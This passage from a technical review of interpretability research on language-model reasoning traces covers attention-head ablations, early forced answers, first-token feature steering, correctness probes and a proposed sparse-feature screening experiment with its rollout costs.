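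| Heads in the set | Share of preference removed | Share restored in another patient's text |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Top 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| Random 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A share above 1 means the model now prefers another letter. The same eight heads did better than random heads on almost every text. The jump in recovery from three heads to eight suggests that several heads work together, so transplanting single heads would have missed much of the effect.

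Once the position and the heads are known, a researcher can also find out what information the heads use. One head matters when the model writes the character that distinguishes a code from a similar code named earlier. Blocking the head's attention to the earlier code removed its whole effect, while blocking the same amount of attention to other codes did not reduce it. However, replacing the earlier code in the text with an unrelated code lowered the model's preference for that character about as much as replacing it with filler. The head's effect therefore depends on what it reads at the earlier code's position, but it may not be comparing the two codes.

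These results explain which code the model writes next in its reasoning, not why its final answer is right. Only 226 of the 2,064 codes belonged in the correct answer. Saha Roy examined 181 cases in which a similar code had come up earlier. The model had considered and rejected that earlier code in only 35% of them, and more often it was just going through the list.

### An answer that can be elicited but is not yet decided

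The model may have settled on a chapter before it writes the letter. To test this, Saha Roy cut the text at earlier positions, added the words "So the code here is" and measured the model's preference for the letter it eventually wrote. In 36% of cases, a lasting strong preference first appeared in the reasoning after the previous code, a median of seven tokens before the letter. In another 29%, the chapter carried over from an earlier code, and in 32% the added words never produced a strong preference.

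The heads that make this early answer possible are mostly different from those at the letter itself. The two top-eight lists have no head in common. Saha Roy ablated 16 heads from each list, either in the 64 tokens of text leading up to the early point or only at the added words:

| Heads ablated | Share of early preference removed, in the reasoning | Share removed, at the added words |
|---|---|---|
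| Found in the reasoning | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| Found at the code's first letter | 0.16 | 1.01 |

Ablating these heads at every position would have shown that both groups matter, but not that they matter at different positions.

Ablating the first group in the reasoning had little effect on the letter in the original text. It removed a median of 4.46 from the preference after the added words but only 0.84 from the preference at the real letter, and it changed the model's choice in 4% of cases. Ablating the second group at the letter removed 4.73. These results suggest that the model doesn't simply decide in the reasoning and write the decision down later.

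Another experiment replaced the vector at the letter's position with one from a case where the model chose a different chapter. The replacement had no effect before layer 16, but from layer 24 on it made the model choose the other chapter. So information about the chapter reaches that position in the middle and later layers, where attention heads gather it from the text. The model could have answered earlier if asked, but it mostly works out the chapter again when it writes the code.

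This argument has one gap. Saha Roy kept the written text fixed after the ablation, so the model could still read any telling words it had already written. In 32% of the cases with an early answer, that answer became available at a word from the code's own description. If the first group of heads helped the model choose such a word, the experiment would miss that part of their effect. It therefore shows only that the decision depends little on the activations those heads leave behind.

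The same caution applies to the forced answers that other researchers use to identify when a model makes a decision in a reasoning trace. To show that the model has decided at a given point, a researcher has to change something there and find that the later answer changes too.

Positions also mattered when Saha Roy trained smaller models to attend to the same text as Qwen3-14B at its decision tokens. In SmolLM3-3B, the top 40 heads restored 0.416 of the choice between similar codes before training and 0.476 after ordinary training on the larger model's traces. Adding the attention training raised this to 0.771, but attention training at random positions lowered it to 0.304. After the attention training at decision tokens, a small set of heads accounted for more of this choice, but the smaller models did not assign codes measurably better.

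### Steering only the first token

The first token of an answer also has the same role in every text. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that act there. They gave six models 1,000 grade-school problems, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They kept the features whose activation at the first generation step differed most between the two requests, steered with each one alone, and selected those that helped most consistently.

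They then used the selected features on new problems, steering only at the first step. They added to the model only the change that steering made in the dictionary's reconstruction, so the dictionary's errors did not enter the model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Features steered | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
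|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These are large effects from an intervention at one position, though a single feature was enough only in the two Llama models. The feature seems to start the reasoning rather than take part in it. In the smaller Llama model, steering changed the most likely first token from numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$" to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Much of the effect may come from starting with that word. Making the model begin with "Let" without steering would show how much.

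He and colleagues also varied the step at which they steered the smaller Llama model. When they steered with one feature, the effect dropped sharply after the first step, while with ten features it faded more gradually. A direct answer is often only about three tokens long, so a later intervention may come when the model has nearly finished. The result therefore shows that the first step is a good place to steer, but not that the feature can work only there.

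The feature's natural activity is less informative than the steering results suggest. The feature was more active with step-by-step prompts than with direct ones, but the correlation was only 0.14, and the feature's activity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. How the feature compares with ordinary steering depends on the model. Steering along a single direction, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.3% reached with the feature. In Qwen3-4B, the same method had no effect, while steering with the features raised accuracy to 60.0%.

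### Trying many positions

A researcher who doesn't know the right position can try many. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made this practical in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* by training a model with only 3 million parameters. Its task, ChainSearch, is a number puzzle in which the model writes out its steps, including any backtracking. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, the model might first multiply 6 by 75, reach a dead end, and have to go back to find 10 × 50 − 75. After every move, a program can check whether the target can still be reached, so each position has an exact label for whether the reasoning is on track.

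Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of a trace, they ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one about 94% of the time. The researchers then steered with ordinary directions for correctness, not dictionary features. They tested 236 combinations of token position, component, strength and method of computing the direction, each on 256 or 512 problems.

No combination consistently helped. In the main test on attention heads, the best result was five corrected answers out of 256, with three or four correct answers spoiled. Steering at more positions changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Even directions trained to make correct answers more likely did not improve the answers the model wrote itself.

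So a position can contain clear information about success without containing a direction that improves the reasoning. This makes sense, because information that a path is a dead end doesn't specify which move to make instead. The search for good settings was also limited. One comparison of steering strengths used only 16 problems per setting, too few to detect an improvement on one problem in fifty. A four-layer model trained on a single puzzle may also organise its reasoning differently from a large model.

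### From an important step to a direction

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, come closest to joining the two stages in ordinary reasoning traces. To score a step, they slightly change the numbers in it, force an answer and see how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If the two differences are $E_{\text{intact}}$ and $E_{\text{changed}}$, the score is

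$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

The second test can reveal the effect of a step that has a copy earlier in the trace. Suppose that changing the step lowers the probability from 95% to 94% when the earlier copy is intact, but from 80% to 5% when the copy is also wrong. The step would score 0.01 on the first test alone, but its combined score is 0.38. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, so a short list of steps would cover most of the large effects.

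The researchers then averaged the activations at the last token of high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones to get a direction. Adding this direction at every token of a step could make the model use a check it would otherwise have ignored, and subtracting it could make the model disregard a step containing an error. This links a step's importance to a direction in the model's activations, and the intervention is applied only to the chosen step. But the direction is an average over many kinds of steps. It may control whether the model uses a step, and it doesn't identify the features that carry the step's content.

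### The same route with features

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that resamples sentences and analyses sparse features on the same traces, although one may exist. The parts are available separately. *Thought Anchors* scores sentences, and the "wait" study screens features at one position with gradients. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes a similar screen for spatial reasoning, followed by exact ablation of the top-ranked features, but doesn't locate a position first. A combined experiment could run as follows:

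1. Resample each sentence of a trace and keep the ten that shift the final answers most.
2. For each of these sentences, choose an output that a single run can measure. In the hexadecimal problem, this could be how strongly the model prefers "decimal" to "binary" as the next word.
3. Estimate the effect of every active feature in the chosen stretch of text with the attribution formula, and keep the 100 feature-position pairs with the largest estimates.
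4. Ablate each pair exactly, at that position alone, and let the model write the rest of the trace many times.
5. Repeat the ablation with random features at the same position and with the same feature at other positions.

The second step is necessary because gradients cannot pass through the words the model samples before its final answer. It also determines which positions to screen. To find out why the model wrote "decimal", a researcher has to screen the positions before that word, which may include the end of the previous sentence. Studying how the sentence containing "decimal" affects later ones requires screening the positions inside it and measuring a later output.

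Locating the sentences first saves a lot of work. Take a trace of 4,000 tokens and a dictionary with 32,768 features at one layer, of which 50 are active on each token. The full table has about 131 million cells and 200,000 active pairs. Ten sentences of 20 tokens contain 10,000 active pairs. At 100 rollouts per test, the costs are:

| What the researcher tests | Number of tests | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
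| Every active pair in the trace | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Every active pair in the ten sentences | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The 100 pairs that pass the gradient screen | 100 | 10,000 |
| Four controls for each of those pairs | 400 | 40,000 |
| All 200 sentences, to find the ten | 200 | 20,000 |

With the screen, the whole experiment takes about 70,000 rollouts, including resampling and controls, which is less than 1% of the number needed to test every active pair.

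But 100 rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the model is right about half the time, the difference between two sets of 100 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An effect of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise, and a few of the 100 pairs would seem to matter by chance. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 2,200 rollouts per set, which is practical only for the most promising few pairs. A single feature at a single token may well have an effect smaller than 1.5 points, so researchers would probably also have to ablate groups of features.

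The gradient screen can fail too. In Saha Roy's first version, a programming error cut off all the paths through later attention layers. On a test of ten decisions, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.36 with the error and 0.84 after it was fixed. The 20 heads with the highest estimates accounted for 48% of the effect of the true top 20 before the fix and 92% after it. The missing paths would matter even more for features in a reasoning step, because those features can affect later text only through attention.

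*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* is a good model for choosing the random features, because its random features match the selected ones in activity. In one test, ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine matched random ones lowered it only to 93.6%. The other positions need similar care, since a position closer to the output can affect it more, whatever the feature. A further control, based on Saha Roy's undecided positions, is to repeat the whole screen on a sentence that the model can replace without changing its answers. Features that also rank highest there are probably not specific to the decision.

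### Starting from the feature

Starting with a feature and then finding the positions where it matters takes less compute if a researcher already has a good candidate. If the feature is active on 40 tokens of a trace, finding where it affects the answer takes only 40 tests, or 4,000 rollouts. The researcher can also repeat the test on other traces.

Good candidate features are hard to find. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) ranks features by their total activation and suppresses the top three, one at a time. In each case the model almost never gave a boxed answer, so the features may have affected the format as much as the reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that another candidate feature responds to phrases like "First, I need to" rather than to reasoning itself. Testing such a feature at every position would show where that style of writing matters.

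An activity ranking can also miss the right feature altogether. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the attribution of an ablation is the sum of a term for average activation and a covariance, which can have either sign. If $f$ is a feature's activation in a text and $p$ is its effect on the output per unit of activation, then averaging over texts gives

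$$\mathbb{E}[f p] = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[p] + \mathrm{Cov}(f, p)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 in one text, where it has no effect on the output, and 0 in another, where each unit would add 1. The first term is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the covariance is −1, so they sum to 0, which matches the feature's lack of contribution in either text. The paper also proves that a score based on activations misses the whole effect of an ablation if it leaves out the positions that were ablated. For example, a ranking computed at the last token of a prompt would miss a feature that acts ten tokens earlier.

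Starting from the position avoids this problem because the screen covers every active feature there, but the result may apply to only one sentence in one trace. Saha Roy could average over 2,064 first letters, and He and colleagues over 1,000 first tokens, because those positions have the same role in every text. A decision to convert a number to decimal may occur only once. To generalise from it, researchers would have to find similar decisions in other traces, check whether the same features rank highest, and then test those features on traces they did not use for the search.
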